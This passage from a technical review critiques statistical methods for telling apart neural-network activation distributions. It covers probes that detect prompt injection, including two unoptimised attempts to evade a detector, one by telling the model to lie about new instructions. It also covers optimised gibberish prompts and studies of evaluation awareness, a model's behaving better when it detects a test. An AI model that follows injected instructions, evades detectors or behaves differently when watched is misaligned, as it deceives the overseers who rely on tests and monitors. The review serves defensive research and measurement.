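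A simple calculation gives similar thresholds. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, and Alice's test prompts have the same distribution as the trusted ones. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an Alice prompt then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. At $S=0.01$, Bob's prompts are 6.4 standard deviations away along one direction, so anyone who knew that direction could separate the two groups almost perfectly. But the shift adds only 41 to the squared distance, less than half its standard deviation, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. At $S=0.1$, the shift adds about 420, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

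The detector fails at $S=0.01$ because, like the squared distance between two averages, it includes noise from every coordinate, which can hide a shift in just one. The quantum entropy score reduces this problem by giving more weight to the shifted direction. In the example, a weight of 55 would raise the AUROC from 0.63 to almost 1 if the test batch were large enough to identify that direction.

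Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so $S$ is an imperfect guide. Some layers of Mistral had a low $S$ but a high AUROC on population, addition and subtraction. A shift along a low-variance direction could produce this result, because it would be small relative to the total variance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

Other detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets as Mahalanobis distance. AUROCs from the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point is more isolated than its neighbours, had a correlation of 0.97 with those from Mahalanobis distance. Counting the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on a test prompt but never on a trusted one gave a correlation of 0.99. A detector based on attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of data brought no improvement.

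Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful as weak detectors where mistakes do little harm. They also warn that the planted behaviours are artificial and that performance on real problems could fall to chance. EleutherAI has since made the work a lower priority.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The quirky-model detectors were given no examples of the anomaly in advance. If researchers can produce labelled examples, they can train a linear probe instead. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) did this for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a document that a language model will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a command to do something else.

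Abdelnabi and colleagues record the last token's activation vector twice, once when the model has read only the user's request and once when it has also read the document. Each time, the prompt ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The difference between the vectors,

$$\Delta=h(\text{request and document})-h(\text{request}),$$

is the activation delta. Subtracting the first vector is meant to remove the variation between users' requests and leave the change caused by the document. A logistic regression probe then learns to tell the deltas of clean documents from those of documents with an injected instruction.

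The injected instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test data included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), malicious requests and coding tasks. In all six models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer gave an AUROC of at least 0.99, while the first layer gave between 0.62 and 0.83.

An injected instruction adds words to a document, so these scores could partly reflect wording. Two classifiers that read only the text also did well on this test set. The openly available Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.974 and the proprietary Prompt Shields had 0.988, compared with 0.996 for the probe on Phi-3 14B. Most of the planted difference was therefore visible in the text. The probe still scored slightly higher, although it had trained on no attacks and Prompt Guard had trained on many.

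Abdelnabi and colleagues tried to rule out simpler cues. In one check on Phi-3 3.8B, the user's request and the injected instruction were both translation tasks. In another, the user's question and the injected question were about the same paragraph. The paper gives identical AUROCs for these two checks at all five layers (0.98 at the first and 0.991 to 0.999 at the others), so one row may be a copying error.

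In a more demanding check, the clean documents also contained questions, phrased as part of the text, such as "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" The injected versions told the model to answer the question. Now the probe's AUROC was 0.618 at the first layer and 0.577 at layer 7, but 0.989 at layer 15 and 0.997 at layer 23. In the earlier layers, the probe had apparently relied on the presence of a question, while in the later layers it could also distinguish a command from a remark. However, each command began with the same request to answer a question, so the commands still had distinctive wording, and the check did not include a text-only classifier.

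Changing the user's request while keeping the document the same gives better evidence that the activations reflect more than the document's wording. Abdelnabi and colleagues did this with a second detector, a small network trained to map the model's states before and after a document close together if the document was clean, and further apart if it contained an injected instruction. They asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations, which were full of instructions that the model should not follow. When the request said only that the text was a conversation, the average distance between the mapped states was 1.15. When the request for the same conversations strongly emphasised that the model should ignore any instructions in the text, the distance fell to 0.54, about the same as for ordinary clean documents.

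However, the distance was about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so it did not show whether an attack would succeed. The detector seems to register that the model has read something as an instruction, which is useful to a defender, but not whether the model follows it.

The probe performed worse on a set of about 13,000 examples that Abdelnabi and colleagues had not built for the study, which included much longer documents, more languages, unusual encodings and subtler phrasing. Without retraining, its AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a proprietary classifier that had trained on similar data and 0.728 for Prompt Guard. Retraining the probe on data of the same kind raised its AUROC to 0.989. Much of its near-perfect performance on the first test set therefore depended on how closely the training examples resembled the test examples, even though that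 test set already contained new kinds of attack.

Two attempts to evade the detector failed. In one, the injected text claimed to be a step in the user's task, and in the other, it told the model to lie about having received new instructions. Neither attack was optimised against the detector, so these results do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who could test many variants.

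### Topological summaries

Fay, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holes in Latent Space*, used activations from the same prompt-injection data to look for differences in the shape of the whole distribution. Their method, persistent homology, places a ball around every activation vector and gradually enlarges them. Two points become connected when their balls touch. Every point starts out separate. As the balls grow, the points merge into clusters, and loops appear and fill in. The method records the radius at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears, and Fay and colleagues summarise these radii in 41 numbers.

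At each layer they drew 64 random samples of clean prompts and 64 of prompts with injected instructions, with 4,096 prompts in each sample. A logistic regression trained on 70% of the samples classified the rest perfectly in all six models. That result is not comparable with the probe's AUROC, because groups of 4,096 prompts are much easier to tell apart than single prompts.

The samples also overlap. The full collection has about 62,000 prompts, so if half of them are clean, each clean prompt appears in about eight of the 64 samples. Almost every prompt in a test sample was then also in a training sample, and the classifier could use chance differences between the two fixed collections. If the summary number behaves like an average, these differences would typically give an AUROC of about 0.65 even if the populations were identical. Overlap alone probably doesn't explain a perfect score,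 but only a test on separate prompts could show how much it contributed.

The most important of the 41 numbers was usually the average radius at which separate points joined a cluster. It depends on the average edge length in the shortest network that connects all the points, so it mainly measures how closely packed they are. Activations from prompts with injected instructions were further apart, and they formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger radii. The average cosine distance between vectors also increased, so a much simpler measure of spread might have detected the same change. The distance may have increased simply because the injected instructions came from several collections, which made the text of those prompts more varied.

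Fay and colleagues also compared neurons across layers. For a single prompt, they plotted each neuron as a point whose coordinates were its activations in two layers, and applied persistent homology to the plot. As a control, they shuffled the neuron indices, which keeps the activation values but breaks the link between a neuron's value in one layer and its value in the other. They report that the control confirmed the patterns were meaningful.

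This permutation test shuffles neurons and leaves the prompt labels unchanged, so its null hypothesis differs from $P=Q$. It tests whether it matters which value in one layer is paired with which value in the other. In a transformer it almost always will, since most coordinates change little from one layer to the next, so the real plot should differ from the shuffled one for clean prompts too. To test whether injected instructions change these patterns, a researcher would have to shuffle the labels "clean" and "injected" across prompts, keeping together any prompts that share a document or an injected task.

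## Comparisons of existing prompt collections

Researchers often compare prompts that other people wrote for other purposes, such as encyclopaedia sentences, tweets or exam questions. Because the researchers did not choose how the two collections would differ, the collections usually differ in several ways at once. The researchers also have no deliberately introduced difference to check their result against. Even when the activations certainly differ, the cause may be the property the collections are labelled with, their vocabulary or the source of the text.

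### Three pairs of concepts

Ponde and colleagues tested whether models separate two concepts less clearly when people find them hard to separate. They compared three pairs, with 100 sentences per class. The first was the computer science and Shakespeare sentences. The second paired sentences about information security, such as "Encryption transforms plaintext into unreadable ciphertext", with sentences about the theory of computation. For the third, they divided tweets about the 2020 US presidential election into hate speech and other tweets, using the corpus's annotations.

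They measured separation as the average cosine distance between sentences from different classes, divided by the average within a class. A ratio of 1 means no separation. They also computed $\tilde F$, the normalised Frobenius distance between the covariance matrices, with a p-value from 1,000 shuffles of the labels.

| Pair | Cosine ratio, GPT-OSS-20B / BERT | $\tilde F$, GPT-OSS-20B / BERT | p-values for $\tilde F$ |
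|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | both below 0.001 |
| Information security, theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | both below 0.001 |
| Hate speech, other tweets | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that related fields move closer together and that the distinction between hate speech and other tweets collapses. The first conclusion has little support. From the first pair to the second, the cosine ratio falls in GPT-OSS-20B but rises in BERT, while $\tilde F$ rises in GPT-OSS-20B and falls in BERT. Both measures drop sharply at the third pair in both models.

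However, the third pair differs from the others in more than the clarity of the concept. Its two classes come from the same platform and concern the same event, whereas the academic sentences differ in subject and therefore in vocabulary. Ponde and colleagues used a single source so that style and topic would not create a difference. This improves the comparison between the two sets of tweets but makes the result harder to compare with those from the academic pairs. In this corpus, even an undisputed distinction, such as whether a tweet asks a question, might also give a ratio close to 1.

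The p-values for the two academic pairs may reflect only the difference between the averages, because of the centring problem described earlier. But all four distances are well above the chance value of 0.82, so the covariances probably do differ.

### A ratio close to 1

The cosine ratio is closely related to the mean-shift ratio $R$. If $u$ and $v$ are activation vectors scaled to length 1, their cosine distance is $\tfrac12\|u-v\|^2$. Averaging this over pairs of different sentences gives

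$$\frac{\text{average between classes}}{\text{average within classes}}=\frac{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_Q+\|\delta\|^2\right)}{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_Q\right)}=1+R .$$

A ratio of 1.012 therefore means that $R$ is 0.012 for the scaled vectors. $R$ can be that small even when two sets hardly overlap, as in the earlier example of a large shift in one coordinate. Ponde and colleagues did not train a probe on the tweets, so their results do not show whether a probe could tell the two classes apart. They say that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible.

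The paper also did not test whether the ratio of 1.012 is above 1 by more than chance. The answer depends on whether the average distance within a class includes each sentence's zero distance from itself, which the paper does not specify. If the vectors have an effective rank between 5 and 10, the chance standard deviation of the ratio is about 0.005, which puts 1.012 two to three standard deviations above 1. But if the average includes the zero distances, it is 1% too small, and identical distributions would give a ratio of 1.010.

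Ponde and colleagues also report that the covariance term makes up 93% to 94% of the Gaussian KL divergence between the two sets of tweets. As shown earlier, sampling error alone can produce a share that high, so this figure is not evidence that the two sets have the same average.

The covariance results are also ambiguous. The p-value of 0.025 for GPT-OSS-20B is below the usual threshold, although Ponde and colleagues call it marginal, and the 0.130 for BERT is above it. These p-values are compatible with a difference of the same size in both models, but also with no difference, particularly since the same 200 tweets were used for both models and for further tests. When Ponde and colleagues put an instruction to classify the text in front of each tweet, the p-values rose to 0.058 and 0.165. The tests probably had low power. In the earlier 50-dimensional example with 100 prompts per set,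 a test based on the same distance missed a correlation of 0.9 between two coordinates about 80% of the time. Disagreement over what counts as hate speech would also make any real difference smaller.

The tweets therefore support only the conclusion that any difference between the classes is small relative to the total variation among tweets at the final layer. They do not show that the models fail to represent hate speech, or that annotators' disagreements have a counterpart in the models' activations, as Ponde and colleagues suggest.

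### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

Benchmark designers often distinguish questions that require knowledge from questions that require reasoning. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad studied this distinction using 100 questions from each of 16 subjects in MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. Eight subjects, including anatomy, law and prehistory, counted as knowledge, and the other eight, including abstract algebra, formal logic and physics, counted as reasoning. All the prompts had the same format.

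Each question's label depends only on its subject, so the subject is the unit of inference. The researchers tried all 12,870 ways of assigning eight of the 16 subjects to each group. For each assignment, they recomputed the mean-shift ratio at every site, selected the site with the largest ratio, trained a new probe there, and tested it on subjects left out of its training data. They set a significance threshold of 0.01 before summarising the results.

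| Model | Largest mean-shift ratio (p) | Probe macro-F1 (p) | Gain over text (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.221 (0.072) | 0.781 (0.0016) | 0.048 (0.29) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.284 (0.0044) | 0.804 (0.0019) | 0.070 (0.18) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.616 (0.0011) | 0.805 (0.0019) | 0.047 (0.29) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.667 (0.0008) | 0.796 (0.0042) | 0.017 (0.44) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.499 (0.0145) | 0.805 (0.0040) | 0.051 (0.30) |

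In all five models the probes score well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even on subjects missing from their training data.

OLMo's ratio of 0.221 could be due to chance, since about 930 of the 12,870 relabellings (7%) produced a maximum at least that large. This is much higher than the ratio of about 0.001 that chance would give at a single site if each group had 800 independent questions.

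Most of the discrepancy arises because questions within a subject are similar. If half of the variance at a site lies between subjects, the design effect is $1+99\times0.5=50.5$, which raises the average chance ratio from 0.00125 to 0.063. The ratio also varies widely around that average because there are only 16 subjects to divide. If the subjects differ mainly along one direction, about 7% of relabellings give a ratio more than three times the average, or above roughly 0.2. Searching over OLMo's 96 sites raises the maximum further, so a ratio of 0.221 would be unsurprising by chance.

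Gemma has a larger ratio than Apertus but a higher p-value, probably because arbitrary divisions of the subjects also produce larger ratios in Gemma. Comparing the two ratios therefore requires their permutation distributions.

Ignoring the subjects can make an arbitrary division look meaningful, as it did for the alphabetical division described earlier. When the researchers relabelled whole subjects, the largest mean-shift ratio for that division was not significant in any of the five models ($p=0.147$ to 0.269).

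### What the activations add to the text

Holding out subjects prevents a probe from memorising which subject belongs to which group, but it does not remove words that several subjects in a group share. For example, algebra, statistics and physics questions all contain numbers and equations, which a probe trained on two of these subjects could use to classify the third.

To check for this, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad trained a classifier on the prompts' text alone. It counted short character strings, gave more weight to rare ones, and reduced the counts to 64 features. They also reduced the activations to 64 features, and used the same classification method and held-out subjects for both. This matching matters because a text classifier with too many features can score badly and make the activations look more informative than they are, as Braun's simulations showed. The text classifier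 scored 0.755 and the activation probes scored 0.773 to 0.825. The gains in the table are the differences between these scores, and none is significant.

Strictly speaking, activations can't contain information about a label that the text lacks, because the model computes them from the text. An ideal text classifier would therefore do at least as well as an ideal probe. The comparison measures whether the model has made the property easier for a simple classifier to find than it was in the character counts, so the result depends on how good the text classifier is. A weak one would make the activations look better, while a large language model reading the text could outperform the probe even if the smaller model represented the distinction clearly.

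Two classifiers can also have equal scores but classify different questions correctly. A more direct test would give one classifier both the text features and the activations, and measure whether it does better than a classifier given only the text features.

The non-significant results do not rule out small or moderate gains. Across relabellings, the gain had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and a 95th percentile between 0.108 and 0.129, depending on the model. An activation probe would therefore have needed a macro-F1 of at least 0.86 to reach $p<0.05$, and about 0.91 to reach the researchers' threshold of 0.01. If the spread across relabellings approximates the sampling error, OLMo's gain of 0.048 is compatible with a true gain between about −0.06 and 0.16.

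All five gains are positive, but they are not independent evidence, because the five models answered the same questions from the same 16 subjects. A lucky choice of subjects would raise all five gains at once. Adding more subjects would reduce this uncertainty more than adding more models.

After the adjustment for wording described earlier, the probes scored between 0.613 and 0.698. Four of the five p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for testing five models.

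Less carefully matched collections can give higher scores. In the supplementary comparison of benchmarks that mostly contained images, the probes scored 0.858 to 0.899, and a classifier given only the text scored about 0.80.

### Whether the same site wins again

If a model distinguished knowledge from reasoning in a particular place, the largest difference should appear there for other questions too. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad repeated the search on two more collections. One had ten subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten answer options per question. The other mixed tasks from different benchmarks, with trivia and medical questions for knowledge, and school mathematics and murder mysteries for reasoning.

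| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Mixed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 3, feed-forward | 3, feed-forward | 5, token mixing |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0, feed-forward | 0, feed-forward | 8, token mixing |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2, feed-forward | 1, token mixing | 11, token mixing |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1, token mixing | 11, feed-forward | 5, feed-forward |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23, feed-forward | 12, token mixing | 14, feed-forward |

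The numbers are layers, counted from zero. In OLMo and Apertus, the ratio was largest at the same layer for the two exam collections, which cover similar subjects. No model had its maximum at the same layer for all three collections. When many layers have similar ratios, small changes can move the maximum by many layers without changing the whole pattern. Between MMLU-Pro and the mixed benchmarks, the correlation of the ratios across layers ranged from −0.05 to 0.92.

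The early sites in four of the models could be explained by differences in wording. The prompts shared a format, so they probably all ended with the same token. In the first layers, differences at that token can come only from information the model has moved there from other positions, and at that depth this information is little more than the individual words. But this evidence is not decisive, because the whitened distance usually selected much later layers, and its maxima were also significant.

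*Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* compares the sets of directions from which probes can read answers in different models. For a single benchmark, these sets were closely aligned even across unrelated models, with a similarity of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. Sets from different benchmarks were nearly at right angles, although those from benchmarks with similar demands overlapped somewhat. A direction found on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to another, even if both benchmarks have the same label.

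Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also measured the ratio in versions of two models saved during training, seven of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 1.0 8B. Both models became much better at answering the questions. Averaged over layers, the residual-stream ratio fell from 0.275 to 0.156 in OLMo but rose from 0.252 to 0.323 in Apertus. The accuracy of OLMo's probes rose slightly, from 0.814 to 0.849, so the falling ratio does not mean that the two kinds of question became harder to tell apart. With only one training run per model, the opposite trends could reflect the training data, the stages of training or chance.

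### Differences that the tests would miss

To find out how informative a null result was, the researchers divided the subjects arbitrarily into groups, added a shift to one group's activations at a fixed site in OLMo, and ran the probe with the adjustment for wording. They did this with shifts in ten random directions.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Directions detected at $p<0.01$ | Average macro-F1 |
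|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 0.724 |

These are poor results for large shifts. A researcher who knew the direction of the two-standard-deviation shift could rank individual prompts with an AUROC of 0.92. The probe probably fails partly because a random direction accounts for little of the total variance, so PCA can discard much of a shift along it. The probe also has to find the shift among large differences between subjects, with only 16 subjects to learn from.

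The full procedure, which also has to select the site, detected none of the ten directions even when the shift was four standard deviations, because the mean-shift ratio never selected the altered site. A real distinction between knowledge and reasoning might lie along a direction with more variance and be easier to find, so the planted shifts don't give a general detection limit. They do show that the method can miss a difference that a probe along the right direction would easily detect. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore conclude only that they found no reusable signature of knowledge or reasoning.

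A null result is strongest when the researcher first states the smallest difference that would matter and shows that the test would usually detect it. The comparison of tweets did not include this check, and the check failed here.

### Pairs of real and generated images

A researcher can match content beforehand instead of adjusting for it afterwards. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) paired each of 793 scene photographs with two generated images. They generated the first from the scene's name and a list of the objects in it, and the second from the same text plus the photograph, which kept the layout roughly the same. They ran all the images through InceptionV3, an image classifier they had trained on such scenes, and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer.

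One test counted a neuron as strongly active if it reached 80% of its highest value on any real photograph. A signed-rank test treats each pair as one observation and checks whether the differences within pairs tend in one direction. The effect size runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every difference favours the original photograph. Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the test with compressed and blurred copies of the photographs to check whether poorer image quality could explain the result.

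| Compared with the original photograph | Pairs with a difference | Original has more active neurons | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from a description | 402 | 60.0% | 0.199 |
| Generated from the photograph | 348 | 68.1% | 0.362 |
| JPEG compression | 304 | 41.8% | −0.164 |
| Mild blur | 295 | 51.5% | 0.031 |
| Medium blur | 302 | 60.6% | 0.212 |

Generated images activated fewer neurons, with p-values below 0.00001. But medium blur reduced the number of active neurons about as much as generating an image from a description did, so a loss of fine detail could explain the lower count for those generated images. Sen Sarma and colleagues argue that generation has a stronger effect than blur because its p-values are smaller, but this confuses the size of an effect with the number of pairs that show it.

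Another of their tests is harder to explain by blur. For neurons that respond to a known kind of object, such as bathtubs, they compared each neuron's activation on photographs containing that object with its activation on the generated versions. The effect size was 0.423 and 0.664 for the two kinds of generated image, and 0.205 for medium blur. This test used about 890 comparisons from 793 photographs, so some photographs were apparently counted more than once. That makes the p-values somewhat too small, but probably not by enough to matter, since they are below $10^{-27}$.

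A third test could not have favoured the generated images. For each pair, Sen Sarma and colleagues counted the neurons that were strongly active on the real photograph, then counted how many of those were also strongly active on the generated image. The second count can never exceed the first, so every difference favoured the real photographs, with an effect size of exactly 1. The same happened for the compressed and blurred copies.

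Even when the lists of objects match, an image made from a description can differ from the photograph in composition, lighting and viewpoint. The description always specified an "interior", but some of the scenes were probably outdoors, since the neurons' labels include snowy mountains and skyscrapers. Images made from the photograph avoid most of these problems, but the generator visibly distorted some of these images, particularly at low resolution.

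Sen Sarma and colleagues again found fewer active neurons for generated images when they used different photographs and a different classifier. This time, images made from the photograph differed less from the originals than images made from a description did (the original had more active neurons in 55.8% and 66.7% of the differing pairs, respectively), which reversed the order in the first experiment. Image quality or fidelity to the original could explain this reversal more easily than a single internal response to fake images could. The study also used only three image generators, which is a small sample for a claim about generated images in general.

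### Prompts with similar effects and different wording

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) matched prompts by their effect on the model's output. For each ordinary prompt, they used an algorithm to search for a string of tokens that would make the model produce similar continuations. These optimised prompts are mostly gibberish. For example, a request for a book site's web address became a string of word fragments and punctuation that included "books" and "gateway URL". They kept between 532 and 1,156 optimised prompts for each of 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also ran the search on a small model they had trained on children's stories.

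They then trained probes to tell optimised prompts from ordinary ones, using the last token's vector at each layer. The probes used only the coordinates where the two sets' averages differed most. (They call this measure the maximum mean difference, or MMD, but it is unrelated to maximum mean discrepancy.) The probes were highly accurate even with few coordinates, while probes trained to separate two sets of ordinary prompts had close to chance accuracy. That comparison is a useful check on the procedure, but both sets contain normal text, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from wording.

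The optimised prompts contained more tokens that are rare in the training data, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. Many ended in unusual punctuation, and because the probe reads the last token, it could succeed by recognising that punctuation. Melamed and colleagues do not report a classifier that uses only the text, and one that counted rare tokens might have done as well as the probe.

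They also report near-chance accuracy for separating ordinary prompts from random ones. This is surprising if the random prompts were strings of random tokens, which should be at least as easy to recognise as optimised prompts.

Whether a probe responds to rare tokens may not matter for a monitor that flags suspicious prompts, as long as attackers keep using those tokens. It matters more for the claim that the model processes optimised and ordinary prompts in fundamentally different ways. Melamed and colleagues tested one version of this claim by setting the coordinates that best distinguish the two sets to zero and measuring how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. The change was larger than for random coordinates, so the model does use the distinctive ones. But in most layers the change was about as large for ordinary prompts as for optimised ones, so ordinary prompts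 depend on these coordinates too.

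## Experiments that keep the task text fixed

Knowledge questions and reasoning questions always differ in wording. But a researcher can change the setting of a question without changing its text. For example, the researcher can give a model the same arithmetic problem twice, once after a notice that the session is a test and once after a notice that a customer needs the answer. The problem's topic, vocabulary and difficulty are then identical in both cases.

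In 2026 researchers mostly used this design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Earlier studies looked for this distinction by comparing activations on benchmark questions with those on real users' requests, but the two also differ in format.

### Crossing context with format

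Let $c$ be 1 for an evaluation prompt and 0 for a deployment prompt (one from ordinary use), and let $f$ be 1 for benchmark format and 0 for casual format. Suppose the average activation vector is

$$h=\alpha+\beta c+\gamma f+\kappa cf .$$

Comparing benchmark questions with casual requests gives $\beta+\gamma+\kappa$, which mixes the effects of context and format. With equal numbers of prompts in all four combinations of context and format, the format term $\gamma$ cancels and the average difference between evaluation and deployment is $\beta+\kappa/2$. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) uses similar groups of matched prompts and also subtracts each group's average, which removes whatever the prompts in that group share.

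*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied this two-by-two design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and casual requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The two sets had matching length distributions. Another language model rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice or structured problems to create deployment prompts in benchmark format. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning.

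A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual requests, and a paired probe was trained on all four combinations. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation, using the last token at layer 24.

| Context and format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
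| Deployment, benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications depended mostly on format and little on tone. When the requests were in academic prose without a benchmark layout, it classified almost none of them as evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used a similar crossed design with 32 to 36 models and treats this sensitivity to format as a general problem.

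The 94.5% isn't clearly an error, though. The label "deployment" is based on where a request came from, and the rewritten prompt doesn't include that information. A question with four lettered options looks like a test, so it would be reasonable for a model that could recognise tests to classify it as one.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the context. This is doubtful, because the probe classified the opening line of every MuTual dialogue as evaluation, although these lines contain no sign of a test. It may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, since the MuTual lines were shorter than the other prompts and the rewritten requests all came from one model. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the standard probe than for the paired one.

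### Twelve notices around the same tasks

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) stated the context in a notice placed before each task and kept the task text identical across notices. Six notices announced an evaluation, such as a red-team exercise, a leaderboard run or a trial monitored by supervisors. Another six described ordinary deployment, such as a private chat or a coding assistant. Noël computed the difference-in-means direction for all 36 pairings of an evaluation notice with a deployment notice, in ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

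When Noël estimated a pairing's direction on two separate halves of the tasks, the estimates had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairings had an average cosine of only 0.375. These figures use activations averaged over the whole prompt, including the notice, but the last token alone gave a similar average across pairings, 0.352. More tasks would not have helped, because the direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set.

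The average cosine of 0.375 includes pairings that share a notice. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all pairings, 39.9% to the evaluation notice and 31.5% to the deployment notice. Two pairings with the same evaluation notice should therefore have a cosine of about $0.273+0.399=0.67$, two with the same deployment notice 0.59, and two with no notice in common 0.27. Of the 35 other pairings, five share a given pairing's evaluation notice, five share its deployment notice and 25 share neither, which gives the reported average of 0.375. The 0.27 figure better indicates how closely two researchers' directions would agree if each wrote their own notices.

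From the same percentages, we can estimate that the squared distance between the average activations for two evaluation notices is about $2\times0.399=0.80$, in units where a typical direction has length 1. Between an evaluation notice and a deployment notice, it is about 0.99. Taking square roots, two evaluation notices are about 90% as far apart as notices of opposite kinds. We should expect some of that distance, since a leaderboard run and a red-team exercise are different situations.

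The common component is still real, because random directions in 2,000 dimensions would have cosines of about 0.02 in size, far below 0.27. Averaging over six notices of each kind helps isolate this component, raising the direction's expected cosine with it from about 0.52 for a single pairing to 0.83.

### Comparing models with one pairing

Researchers have used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that awareness scores rise with model size, while Manek reported the opposite in 2026. Noël repeated the comparison on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment, and scored each model by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

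The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 over the 36 pairings, with 21 positive and 15 negative. When the monitored-trial notice was the evaluation notice, the correlation was −0.82 if it was paired with the private-chat notice and +0.94 if it was paired with a notice about an agent partway through a job.

Correlations from four models would scatter this widely by chance, because for four normally distributed points with no true relationship, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Noël therefore estimated each pairing's trend on separate halves of the 400 prompts, and the two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78. So the choice of notices affects the trend among these four models, but the trend may reflect peculiarities of the four rather than their size. Noël also points out that both published correlations fall within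 the range from the 36 pairings, but this is weak support because the range covers nearly every possible correlation.

Noël then separated the variance in the scores into parts due to the model, the pairing, the tasks and their interactions. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance of the models' average scores, $\sigma_{mp}^2$ the variance from models responding differently to different pairings, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ the corresponding variance for sets of tasks, and $\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$ the remaining variance in how the models compare. With $k$ pairings and $n$ sets of tasks, the reliability of a comparison between models is

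$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mp}^2/k+\sigma_{mi}^2/n+\sigma_{\text{res}}^2/(kn)} .$$

A value of 1 means that the models would keep the same relative scores with any pairing and any tasks. For Qwen2.5, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance, and the interaction between model and pairing accounted for most of the rest. The reliability was 0.018 with one pairing and one set of tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that $\sigma_{mp}^2$ is about 47 times $\sigma_m^2$. Unlimited pairings would raise it to 0.541.

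The four small models come from one family and may be alike, which could also explain why the model's share was only 0.8%. That share was 3.2% in six Qwen3 models and 13.1% in four OLMo-2 models, so the 0.8% does not generalize. In both of these families, the interaction with the pairing was still larger than the model's share.

Details that published methods leave out also affected the results. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fit one published description but differed in choices such as which layers to search and whether to drop the start token. When added to the analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance. At one stage of the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of a main result.

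### A direction with no content

Keeping the task text fixed while building a direction does not remove text differences from the prompts used to score it. In the 400 scoring prompts, the testing examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples were real requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

Even a random direction separates two sets that differ this much. Along a random unit direction in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared gap between the means is $\|\delta\|^2/d$ and the expected variance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The dimension cancels, so the typical gap in standard deviations is $\|\delta\|/\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$. Noël used this formula to predict an average AUROC of 0.570 for random directions at a single layer, and measured 0.599. Choosing the best of several dozen layers raises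 the score further.

Noël's main control removes the direction's meaning and keeps everything else. It uses Manek's published pairs, in which each question appears with the answer letter swapped, and randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, as in a sign-flip test. Across four models and two prompt formats, the resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published directions' scores. With one prompt format, only one model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the control. With the other format, two other models' scores were, so no model passed with both. The published scores are therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, although they don't rule it out.

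### Sixteen matched pairs

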